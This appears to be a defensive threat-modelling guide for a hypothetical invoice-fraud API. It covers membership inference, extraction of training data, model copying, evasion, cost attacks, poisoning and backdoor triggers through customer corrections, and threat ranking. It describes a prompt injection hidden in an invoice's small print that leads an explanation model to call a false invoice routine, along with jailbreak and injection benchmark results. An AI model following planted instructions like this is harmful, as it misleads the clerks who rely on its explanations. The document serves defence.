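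It has proved hard to tell whether a particular text was in a large language model's training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues attacked models with up to 12 billion parameters and mostly did little better than guessing. Such models are trained on each text only about once, among billions of others, and a text outside the training data may share long passages with one inside it. The researchers attributed some earlier successes to tests in which the texts outside the training data were more recent than those inside it, so an attack could succeed by detecting a text's date.

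Stronger attacks do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many comparison models to attack models with up to a billion parameters. They measured AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their attacks beat guessing but stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions.

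Fine-tuning is riskier because the model sees fewer records, often several times each. In *Practical Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported an AUC of about 0.9 for their attack. The invoice company fine-tunes its model, so this result is more relevant to it than the weak attacks on general models. But the attack uses the probabilities a model assigns to text, and the company's API returns only a fraud score. The company could run the comparison on its own model, since it knows which invoices it trained on.

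### Getting the training text itself

A model that writes text can sometimes repeat text from its training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated a large amount of text, selected 1,800 samples that the model predicted unusually well, and confirmed that 604 contained memorised text. Some of these included people's names and contact details.

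Training a model to behave as an assistant hides memorised training data without erasing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT output raw text instead of its usual chat replies. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages from its training data.

Newer commercial models still leak famous texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four of them to continue the opening of a book and then keep going. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced about 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel, even though the researchers did not try to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of it after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

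Models memorise repeated text, such as a widely quoted novel, far more readily than text that appears once, such as a single invoice. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that removing duplicates made models emit memorised text about ten times less often. The invoice company should therefore search for invoices that both supplier A and reseller B have sold it, and remove the extra copies. This takes little work and also makes the evaluation more reliable, since a copy of a training invoice may otherwise end up in the test set.

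The company's scoring model returns only a number, so it can't output the text of an invoice. An attacker who already knows most of an invoice could try different values for the missing part, such as the total, and look for one that gets an unusual score, but this relies on the same weak signal as membership inference. The hosted model can output text, but it has not trained on the company's invoices if its owner has kept to the contract forbidding this. The risk would rise sharply if the company fine-tuned its own model to write the explanations in order to save money.

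### What the defences can and can't do

**Less detailed outputs.** Rounding the score makes copying slower, as the two-input example shows, and weakens membership inference. It also makes the score less useful to honest customers. A customer who holds payments scoring above 0.85 can't apply that rule to a score rounded to 0.8 or 0.9. The company could return one decimal place by default and offer two to customers it has checked. Limiting explanations to high scores, as already suggested for the hosted model, would also give a copier less to train on.

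Developers of language models have done something similar by hiding or summarising the model's reasoning. OpenAI's July campaign shows a weakness of giving customers an encrypted copy of the hidden reasoning, because the model could still read it. Even when the reasoning stays hidden, customers still receive the final answers, which are useful training data.

**Identity checks.** Identity checks make each new account more expensive to open. Anthropic has tightened verification for student, research and start-up accounts, which copiers had often exploited. The invoice company has only 4,000 customers, all businesses, so it can look up each one in a company register and phone it. This would be much harder for a service with millions of individual users. Identity checks don't stop a verified customer from selling its access or its logs.

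**Linking accounts.** The operator looks for signs that many accounts belong to one party and applies its limits to the whole group. Anthropic noticed accounts with shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. The US agencies suggest watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.

Suppose 40 of the invented company's accounts each send 7,500 requests a month, and each looks average on its own. If all 40 shared the same two bank cards, the company would see a single customer sending 300,000 requests a month and could ask what the requests are for.

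The contents of requests can also link accounts. An ordinary customer sends an invoice once, soon after receiving it. Someone trying to work out how the model behaves may send the same invoice 50 times with a different total each time, or spread those 50 versions over 50 accounts. A rival with a large collection of real invoices would not leave this pattern.

Links between accounts can also be wrong. If the accounting-software firm from the earlier example gave its 900 clients separate accounts that all connect from its own servers, closing linked accounts automatically would cut off every client. A link is a reason to contact the customer, and perhaps to limit the group to its current volume until the customer replies.

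**Differential privacy.** This is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let *S* be any set of possible models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*:

```
P(training on D gives a model in S) <= e^ε * P(training on D' gives a model in S) + δ
```

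A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual method limits how far each record can move the weights at each training step and then adds random noise.

The definition of differential privacy limits every membership attack, including those not yet invented. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members and ε is 1, it can find at most about 2.7% of members. At an ε of 5, the formula allows it to find all of them, so the guarantee is of no practical use at that error rate, although the noise may still help.

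The guarantee also covers less than it may seem to, because an ε of 1 per invoice can become 20 for a business with 20 invoices in the training set. Each monthly retraining weakens the guarantee further. The noise also reduces accuracy. In 2025, Google Research announced *VaultGemma*, a one-billion-parameter language model with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and likened its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Fine-tuning with noise reduces accuracy less than training from scratch does, but the noise hides rare patterns most, and a fraud detector depends on those patterns.

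Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction. It hides individual records, while a copier wants the general behaviour that they taught the model.

**Altering responses to suspected copiers.** The US agencies recommend that AI companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected copiers, so that the copied data is worth less. This doesn't inconvenience other customers or alert the copier, who might otherwise switch accounts, but it depends on the company identifying copiers correctly.

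Suppose four of the invoice company's 4,000 customers are copying its model. Its detector correctly flags three of them, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 40 honest customers. Over 90% of the customers who get altered scores would then be innocent. At 7,500 requests each, they would receive 300,000 altered scores a month. If 1% of their invoices are fraudulent, the company would be tampering with its own judgement of 3,000 real frauds, and a customer who paid one of them would have no way of knowing why the score was low. (All these figures are invented.)

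Small alterations would do less harm, but they would also hinder the copier less. If the changes are random, training on many answers averages most of them out. The copier may notice larger changes. The agencies say that Chinese developers check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures. A copier with two accounts could send the same invoice through both and compare the scores.

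Altered answers may make sense for a chatbot when the operator is almost certain that a group of accounts is attacking it and the requests have no plausible honest use. They are unsuitable for a service whose customers act on each score. The invoice company can instead tell a suspected customer that it will get rounded scores and no explanations until it proves its identity. An honest customer would be annoyed but could still rely on the scores.

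## How inputs to a public API can mislead, overload or retrain a model

Attackers can copy the hypothetical invoice company's model by using its API's outputs. They can also exploit the API's inputs, because customers choose the requests and other businesses write the invoices in them. A hostile input can get a false invoice a low score, increase the company's computing bill, or enter the training set as a correction.

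### How fraudsters find an invoice that passes

Researchers were evading simple spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to evade neural networks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, that method needed full access to the model, but later ones work with queries alone. The attacker changes an input, looks at the model's output, and keeps the changes that help. If a fraud detector returns a score, the attacker can see whether a change helped even when the invoice is still flagged, but if it returns only "fraud" or "not fraud", the attacker can see only when the label changes.

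Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, and the company's average customer sends 7,500 a month. But invoices are harder to alter than images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, and the altered text still has to make sense.

An attacker can also practise on a substitute model, trained on his own invoices or on scores collected from the API. He works out what fools the substitute and sends the real service only the finished invoice. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to separate the classes in similar ways. Researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection using a model they had trained to imitate it.

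Real fraudsters have used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, including by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The evasive phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found used similarly simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

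Simple trial and error works partly because a fraudster can rewrite the whole invoice, as long as somebody still pays it, whereas many experiments allow only changes that a person would hardly notice. He also needs only one version to pass. If each new version had an independent 5% chance of passing (an invented figure), he would have a 64% chance of at least one success with 20 versions and a 95% chance with 60.

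Vassilev and colleagues single out three defences that have stood up to strong attacks:

- Adversarial training adds misleading examples, with their correct labels, to the training data.
- Randomised smoothing gives the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, which guarantees that answer against sufficiently small changes.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that certain changes can't alter the answer.

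The first two reduce accuracy, and the third needs too much computation for large models. A guarantee about small changes also doesn't cover a completely rewritten invoice. Many other defences have failed. One research team defeated 10 methods of detecting such inputs, and another defeated 13 defences.

Marshall and colleagues suggest a design in which honest-looking features can never lower the score, so padding an invoice with them achieves nothing. The company would lose some accuracy, because those features carry information. It can also advise customers to confirm any new bank account by phone, a check that the wording of the invoice cannot influence.

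Marshall and colleagues also suggest a minimum time between calls. With a one-minute gap, 1,000 queries would take about 17 hours. But an honest customer who uploads a month's 7,500 invoices at once would wait more than five days.

Evasion may appear in the logs as a series of similar invoices from one account with falling scores. Another sign is strong disagreement between two models about the same invoice, which the company could look for by keeping an older model running. But honest customers also resend invoices after fixing mistakes, and two models often disagree about unusual invoices. Practice on a substitute model leaves no trace in the logs, and no single account would show a pattern if the fraudster sent each version of the invoice to a different customer.

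### An invoice that addresses the explanation model

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in the small print of his invoice, telling any software that summarises the document to describe the supplier as long established and leave out its bank details. The scoring model gives the invoice a score of 0.9. The hosted model, which receives the same text to explain that score, may follow the instruction and write that the invoice looks routine. A busy clerk who trusts the explanation more than the score could then pay the invoice.

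The harm depends on what the company lets the model read and do. These versions of the service are invented:

| What the model can read | What it can do | What the hidden line could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A list of reasons in fixed wording | Return text | Nothing, because the line never reaches the model |
| One invoice and its score | Return text | A misleading explanation beside a correct score |
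| All of the customer's invoices | Return text | An explanation that quotes another supplier's prices, which the customer might forward |
| All of the customer's invoices | Open web links | Delivery of those prices to the fraudster's website |
| All of the customer's invoices | Release payments | Payment of the false invoice |

Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can mislead a team about the remedy. A team can prevent SQL injection by sending the database commands and data separately, so that it never runs the data as commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, because a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks a team should assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools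 allow.

#### How well current models resist

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. Participants planted text in material such as emails, code files and web pages. In most scenarios, they had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no hint of it in its final answer. About 3% of some 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

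Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, information that real attackers often lack. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. In one scenario, which resembles the invoice case, a planted email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The user saw a normal summary and missed the deadline.

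Defences added to a model have often failed against attackers who study them first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most with an attack success rate above 90%.

Newer models do better. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 attacks, collected with Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic measured its competitors' models itself, and it warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security.

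In another of its tests, an automated attacker attacked each of 40 coding tasks 200 times. Against Opus 5 in its extended-thinking mode, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but 13 tasks had at least one success. An extra check on incoming text reduced that to four tasks. The attacker had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might do better.

With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 web-browsing scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal because OpenAI had admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The data don't fully support the headline, since even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

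Results also vary with the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Developers don't all test the same tasks. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in one setting and with attacks it already knew. The invoice company should ask its provider for results on a task like its own, such as summarising a hostile document.

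#### What the company can do about it

The most reliable defence is to send the hosted model a list of reasons in fixed wording instead of the invoice, which the company already has reason to do for confidentiality. If it must send invoice text, marking that text as data makes an attack harder. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The company's own software can also print the score and the main reason above each explanation, so the clerk sees them whatever the model writes.

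If the company later gives the model tools, Microsoft recommends giving it only the access its task requires and requiring human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion: a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A model reading a stranger's invoice would have no access to payments.

An explanation that contradicts the score, or leaves out the main reason for it, is the clearest sign of an attack in the logs. A short program can check for both, but it may miss a subtle slant. If the model can use tools, failed tool calls can also reveal an attacker who is still refining his text. To trace a bad explanation back to an invoice, the company has to store the exact text it sent to the model. The log will then include the hostile line, which could also mislead an AI assistant that helps support staff search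 the log.

### Requests that are slow or expensive

Every request costs the company money, whether or not anyone needs the answer. Suppose each request costs $0.002. The usual 30 million requests then cost $60,000 a month, and 10 million extra would add $20,000, but a one-third rise in traffic would be hard to miss. An attacker can add the same cost with fewer requests by making each one more expensive. If cost rises in proportion to length, an invoice 100 times longer than usual costs $0.20 to process, so 100,000 of them cost $20,000. Fourteen accounts sending at the average monthly rate could submit that many.

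Vassilev and colleagues use the term energy-latency attacks for inputs that make a model consume more time or power. Researchers have developed them for image and language models using only query access. Prompt injection can have a similar effect, since a brief instruction on an invoice can give the hosted model a long task to do before it answers. The request would come from the customer who received the invoice, so the company might blame the customer instead of the attacker.

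Brauchler adds that attackers may want the computing power for themselves. A customer could write ordinary questions on fake invoices and use the explanation service as a cheap chatbot. The company can reject documents that lack an amount, an issuer or a date, but the customer could easily add those.

Charging per request protects the company only if the price covers the most expensive request it accepts. With a flat fee, a free trial or a stolen key, somebody other than the attacker pays. The company should limit the length of invoices and explanations, stop any request that runs too long, and base allowances on the computing used instead of the number of requests. It needs an allowance for each account as well as for the whole service, because one attacker could use up a single shared allowance and shut out every customer.

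Marshall and colleagues describe how attackers can also overload people, by producing so many false alarms that staff can't pick out the real ones. A fraudster might send a customer 300 clumsy fake invoices so that a tired reviewer approves the careful one that follows. Grouping alerts by bank account or issuer would help unless the fraudster used different details on every invoice.

The logs should record the time and cost of each request, so that the company can spot accounts whose averages suddenly rise. But some honest customers, such as builders, send very long invoices, and many are busiest at the end of the month. If an attacker spreads requests over many accounts, only the total will look unusual, and the company can't tell from it which accounts to limit.

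### Corrections that become training data

Customers' corrections enter the training set with their labels. Attackers used similar openings against Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal. If 20 attacker accounts each sent 50 corrections, the average number, they would supply 1,000. That is only 0.05% of the training set, but some backdoor experiments needed no more records than that, and none of the accounts would look unusually active.

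The attacker may want to clear his own false invoices or to harm someone else. If he reports a rival's honest invoices as fraud, the model may learn to give them high fraud scores, and customers will hold back payments. Marshall and colleagues mention trolls who misuse certain words until an automated system bans those words, which locks out legitimate users whose names match them.

Corrections can also bias the model without an attacker. A customer notices a false alarm at once but may not discover a missed fraud for months, so the company probably receives more corrections that lower scores than corrections that raise them.

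A cap of 100 corrections per account would stop one account from sending 20,000, but it would not affect the 20 accounts that each send an average number. A cap of 10 would cut their combined contribution from 1,000 to 200, but it would also discard at least 80% of all corrections. A limit on how many corrections per business the model learns from would work better. If that limit were five, an attacker who wanted to clear a single business could add only five corrections, however many accounts he had. To plant a trigger phrase with 1,000 corrections, he would need invoices from 200 businesses.

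If the company holds corrections for 60 days before training on them, victims have time to complain, and the company can discard corrections from accounts that turn out to be fraudulent. The delay hardly hinders a patient attacker, however. Like the quarantine for suppliers' deliveries, it also keeps recent frauds out of training, so the company could make an exception for corrections that come with evidence, such as a bank's fraud report.

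The company could also wait for unrelated customers to agree about the business or its bank account, since two customers rarely receive the same invoice. It should check that these customers don't share an owner, a payment card or a network, because one person with 20 accounts can confirm his own claims. If a new business has only one customer, someone has to ask for proof that the goods arrived.

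Finally, the company can evaluate the corrections by training one model with them and one without, as it can for reseller B's data. It should compare the two models on test invoices it has collected and labelled itself, and list the businesses whose scores moved most. Corrections must stay out of the test set, or false ones will make a poisoned model look accurate.

The company can search its logs for groups of corrections that concern one business or share an odd phrase, especially if they come from new accounts. But honest customers produce the same pattern when the model misjudges a supplier that many of them use, and an attacker can avoid looking new by opening accounts a year early and behaving normally until he needs them.

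### Fine-tuning endpoints, stolen keys and resold access

A fine-tuning endpoint lets customers upload examples and receive their own version of a model. The invented company doesn't offer one, but a large customer might ask for it. Stolen keys and resold access need no new feature, since both work through the existing API. Each of the three adds a question to the table of entry points:

| Entry point | Question it adds | Sign in the logs | Limits of the sign |
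|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning endpoint | Whose scores can the uploaded examples change? | The customer's version scores the company's fixed test invoices very differently | Customers fine-tune in order to change scores, and a backdoor stays hidden without its trigger |
| Stolen key | What can a thief do before someone revokes the key? | Requests come from a new network, at odd hours, or about businesses the customer has never dealt with | The customer may have changed its software, and a thief inside its network looks normal |
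| Resold access | Who sent the request, and can the company block that party alone? | One account sends invoices addressed to many unrelated businesses | Accounting firms do this legitimately, and a reseller can spread its clients over several accounts |

Examples uploaded by a customer should affect only that customer's version of the model. Even then, a dishonest employee could train his employer's version to pass invoices from a company he secretly owns. The customer should have a second person approve each upload, and the API provider should keep the examples so that it can investigate later.

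The company can limit the damage from stolen keys by issuing separate ones for scoring, corrections and fine-tuning. A thief who finds the scoring key in a customer's invoice software could then run up a bill and test false invoices, but could not retrain a model.

Resold access complicates every per-account limit. If an accounting firm's 900 clients shared one allowance of 100 corrections, most of them could not influence the model. Client identifiers would let the company give each client its own allowance, but a dishonest reseller could invent 900 clients and multiply its influence. The company should count all of a reseller's clients as one customer until it has verified them.

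## How to rank the threats and choose defences

The invented invoice company can't afford every defence, so it must decide which threats to spend money on first. Four threats are enough to show how the ranking methods differ: a backdoor planted through a data supplier, a breach at a supplier that holds the company's invoices, a customer who copies the model, and an attack that runs up the computing bill. The company's figures in this section are also invented.

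| Threat | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | At the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier backdoor | 0.5–5% | $20M | $0.10M–$1.00M | $0.55M |
| Supplier breach | 5–15% | $6M | $0.30M–$0.90M | $0.60M |
| Model copying | 20–60% | $1M | $0.20M–$0.60M | $0.40M |
| Cost attack | 50–90% | $0.1M | $0.05M–$0.09M | $0.07M |

### Likelihood times impact

The table multiplies the chance of each attack by the loss it would cause. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an older guide, recommends weighing probability and damage in this way, and accepts that some threats don't justify the cost of a defence. Working in dollars lets the company compare the expected loss from a threat with the price of stopping it, and lets anyone who disagrees point to the number they dispute.

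The supplier breach has the highest midpoint, but the ranges for the first three threats overlap so much that any of them could be the largest. The calculation shows only that the cost attack comes last, because the top of its range is below the bottom of all the others.

Even the choice of midpoint affects the order. When the top of a range is ten times the bottom, as it is for the backdoor, many analysts prefer the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. That is about 1.6% for the backdoor, which lowers its expected loss to $0.32M. The same method gives $0.35M for copying, so the backdoor drops from second place to third.

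Many teams multiply scores for likelihood and impact instead of estimating losses in dollars. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) does this for a healthcare system built on a language model. Scores are quicker to agree on, but multiplying them can mislead. On scales from 1 to 5, the company might give the backdoor a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, and the cost attack a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1. Both would score 5, although the backdoor's expected loss at the midpoint is about eight times that of the cost attack.

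The healthcare paper scores each risk by its most plausible attack path. This keeps the work manageable but understates a risk when an attack could succeed through several paths. If three independent paths each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%.

Finer rating scales don't help much. Microsoft's early DREAD method rated threats on qualities such as how easily an attacker could discover a flaw. In eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?*, David LeBlanc says he doesn't know what separates a discoverability score of six from a seven. Users later cut the scale to three levels. Another specialist in the article still usually recommends DREAD, arguing that a finished simple threat model is better than an unfinished complex one.

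Practitioners have also argued about whether probability belongs in threat modelling. In *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (Shostack + Friends Blog), Shostack questions whether a team should assess each problem twice, once in the threat model and again when it sorts its bugs. Wendy Nather, a security specialist, replies that it should, because threat modelling matters most at the design stage, before the bugs exist. Idoneous Security (2011) adds that targeted and opportunistic attacks call for different responses, and that the attacker's motivation distinguishes them. At the invoice company, a thief with a stolen key will give up if the key stops working, but a fraudster who has spent a year selling invoices to reseller B will probably try something else.

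Setting priorities early may not slow a team down much. In the small vehicle-software study by Tuma and colleagues, the team that did so found 2.6 correct threats an hour, compared with 3 for the other team.

### Where the probabilities can come from

The team can split the yearly probability of a successful attack into the chance that someone tries it and the chance that an attempt works, and can estimate the second from its own tests. If the backdoor succeeds in half of the company's test runs and the team puts the chance of an attempt at 1–10% a year, the yearly probability is the 0.5–5% in the table. Nearly all of the uncertainty then comes from the chance of an attempt, which no test of the model can measure.

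The company's logs are a reasonable source for common attacks that leave traces, such as stolen keys and floods of requests, but they are much less useful for rare ones. Suppose the company has used four suppliers for five years and never found a backdoor. Even if it would have noticed every backdoor, 20 supplier-years without a case are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% a year for each supplier (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

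Incident databases cover more companies, but their records are sparse. Only 12 of the 93 threats that Foundjem and colleagues collected came from the AI Incident Database. The team ranking the threats can't turn that figure into a yearly rate, because it counts distinct threats rather than attacks. It would also need the number of companies exposed to each threat, which nobody records.

The databases undercount attacks because an attack appears in one only if the victim notices it, recognises it as an attack and lets the public find out. A company whose service goes down will notice within minutes, but one with a backdoored model may never know, and queries from someone copying a model look like normal customer use. Multiplying every count by the same factor would not correct this, because the share of attacks that stay hidden differs by type. A team that relied on raw counts would tend to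 rank visible attacks too high relative to silent ones.

Expert estimates fill the remaining gaps. Team members can write down their ranges separately before discussing them, so that they don't all adopt the most senior person's guess. If one person writes 0.5% and another 5%, the team should keep the whole range and note the reasons for each figure.

### Fixed severity scales

A fixed scale avoids probabilities by setting a severity level for each kind of flaw in advance. Microsoft's version is known as a bug bar. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended it to AI so that outside researchers and the company's own engineers could discuss the impact of a reported flaw in the same terms. The levels that Microsoft listed in June 2026 include these:

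| What the attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, through prompt injection or an altered input, with no action by the user | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the user clicks something | Important |
| Copy a model whose weights are confidential | Critical |
| Reconstruct confidential training records | Important |
| Work out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |

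Microsoft says it always prioritises fixing Critical and Important flaws in its online services. In December 2024, its reward scheme for reported AI flaws paid up to $30,000 for a Critical flaw and nothing for a Moderate one.

*The DREAD Pirates*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, lists qualities that a bug-ranking system might need, including consistency between raters, fewer arguments and ratings that rarely change. A bug bar does well on all of these because two engineers who look up the same flaw should find the same level. By contrast, the post describes DREAD as a poor method that has survived partly because of its name.

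The levels fit the company that wrote them, which makes them less useful to others. On Microsoft's scale, copying the invoice model would be Critical, although the model's owner expects to lose only $1M from it. The supplier backdoor would have no level, because the June 2026 list lacks the poisoning category that Microsoft's 2023 announcement included. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) describe a compromised data provider in a supplement to the bug bar, but the supplement has no severity levels and refers readers to the newer list. In 2023 Microsoft also counted extracting a model's hidden instructions as a vulnerability, but it no longer does.

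Even the 2023 category would have helped only after the damage, because it required a demonstrable effect on the final model, such as a backdoor that survived training and responded to its trigger. That condition is sensible for rewarding a researcher, but the invoice company has to decide whether to train on reseller B's file before any such proof exists.

The company could write its own short scale. "Critical" might cover any flaw that lets an outsider change the scores that other customers see, and "Important" any flaw that exposes one customer's invoices to another. The backdoor would then be Critical even if nobody could estimate its probability. But a scale with few levels gives some threats the same rating. If eight threats are Critical and the budget covers three, the team needs another way to choose.

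Fixed scales are still spreading. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic proposed a shared scale in June 2026 for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's restrictions. Anthropic based the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### Attack graphs

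An attack graph shows how an attacker could combine several steps to reach a goal. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, extended an existing tool for drawing such graphs, MulVAL, to cover attacks on machine learning. Each step has conditions, such as a reachable server or permission to query the model. The tool combines their probabilities as follows:

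```
if the attacker needs both conditions:   p1 * p2
if either condition is enough:           p1 + p2 - p1*p2
risk                                     = impact * likelihood
```

Eight experts rated the attacks by comparing features in pairs, for example judging which of two kinds of access is harder to obtain. Their agreement was strong, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated evasion and model extraction through queries as the most severe attacks because these require little of the attacker. Poisoning scored fairly low despite its impact because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

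Bitton and colleagues then worked through a small invented network in which an attacker can cause a wrong prediction in two ways. The first is to query the model with altered inputs until one succeeds. The second is to break into a web server, use it to reach the database that holds the training data, and poison the model.

| Route | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion through queries | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
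| Break-in, then poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The result suggests dealing with evasion first if the poisoning attacker has to carry out both break-ins, which the factors 0.71 and 0.61 represent. An attacker who already supplies the training data needs neither break-in. For that attacker, the risk of the poisoning route is 0.35 × 0.66, or 0.23, and poisoning comes first.

This reversal applies most directly to the invoice company's customers, because the poisoning attack in the example also requires some control over the labels, which customers have when they send corrections. Reseller B's sources don't have that control, so they would need a clean-label attack, which the example does not score. In either case, a company that buys its data can't rely on the experts' low rating for poisoning, because that rating assumes an outsider who has to break in.

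The exact numbers are not very reliable because they are converted from ratings such as "low" and "medium", not measured. The study's formula also gives an attack with low performance a value of 0.71, while its example uses 0.35. The example's value makes more sense, since a less effective attack should succeed less often, but with the formula's value the two original routes would tie at about 0.20. Multiplying the steps' probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, but an attacker skilled enough for the first break-in is more likely to manage the second.

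Attack graphs are more useful for showing where a defence would help. In the example, repairing the database would block the poisoning route but not evasion. A list of separate threats would not make this obvious. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses attack paths to select and compare defences for systems built on language models. It bases impact on the attacker's final goal and likelihood on the steps leading to it. *ATAG* (2025) finds attack paths through applications made of several AI agents and sorts them by risk.

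Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that someone must keep adding new attacks to the tool. A dangerous route can also disappear from the graph if a step is missing. The invoice company has only twelve entry points, so it could sketch the routes to its two or three worst outcomes by hand and leave out the probabilities.

### Impact first, likelihood second

In its 2026 post on AI risk, Microsoft recommends using impact to decide which threats to address first and likelihood to decide how to respond. A rare but severe failure may call for a person to investigate and escalate it, while a frequent one needs automatic controls. Every threat should have a response plan, however unlikely it seems.

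This ranks the backdoor first for the invoice company, followed by the breach, copying and the cost attack. To respond to the backdoor, the company would rely on named people who can withdraw the model and restore an older one. Cost attacks happen most years, so the company would handle them with automatic limits.

Teams can rank threats by multiplying impact by likelihood, as long as they count failures per month or year rather than per request. At 30 million requests a month, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day. If each failure costs a customer $50,000, the average loss is only five cents per request but $1.5M per month. Microsoft argues that the multiplication "doesn't work for massively scaled systems", because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, but this is a problem only if the team uses the probability per request.

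A better reason to start with impact is that an average hides a loss the company couldn't survive. The backdoor costs only $0.55M in an average year, but a single $20M loss could bankrupt the company. Impact is also often easier to estimate than likelihood. The company can work out what a month of false invoices would cost its customers, but it can only guess how many fraudsters are considering the attack.

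Ranking by impact is also difficult because almost any threat looks catastrophic if someone imagines a bad enough outcome. A customer who copies the model could, in theory, put the company out of business. The team should therefore estimate the impact of a specific event, such as the one in its threat statement, and apply the same standard to every threat. Impact alone is also not enough to decide how much to spend, because a $1M defence against the backdoor might barely reduce the risk.

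At this company, the breach ranks first at the midpoints, copying ranks first on Microsoft's bug bar, and the backdoor ranks first by impact. The company can use impact to decide which threats to analyse fully, and expected losses to compare the defences against them.

### What each defence is worth

A cheap defence against a lower-ranked threat may be worth buying before a defence against the top-ranked one. The company is considering narrower supplier keys, which it expects to halve breach losses, and account linking, which should cut copying losses by 40%.

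| Defence | Yearly cost | Saving at the low end | At the midpoint | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower supplier keys | $50,000 | $0.15M | $0.30M | $0.45M |
| Account linking | $200,000 | $0.08M | $0.16M | $0.24M |

The keys pay for themselves across the whole range. The company can also calculate the yearly chance of attack at which a defence breaks even:

```
break-even chance = yearly cost / (loss * share of the loss prevented)
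```

The keys break even at a probability of $50,000 / ($6M × 0.5), or about 1.7%. This is well below the lowest estimate of 5%, so the team can buy them without agreeing on a probability. Account linking breaks even at 50%, so it pays only if the probability is near the top of the 20–60% range.

These costs should include more than the purchase price. Microsoft says extra controls for AI systems add complexity, slow responses and create work in logging, review and human approval. If linking accounts required a full-time employee to answer annoyed customers, $200,000 might be too low an estimate.

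Choosing a defence against the backdoor is harder. Suppose that detailed provenance records and a store of old model versions cost $150,000 a year and cut backdoor losses by 30%, because the company could remove the bad records sooner. They would save between $30,000 and $300,000, and break even at a 2.5% chance of a backdoor, roughly the middle of the range. Expected loss doesn't settle the decision, so the company can also consider how severe the loss would be. If it might not survive a $20M loss, it has good reason to buy the protection.

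### Defences that cover several threats

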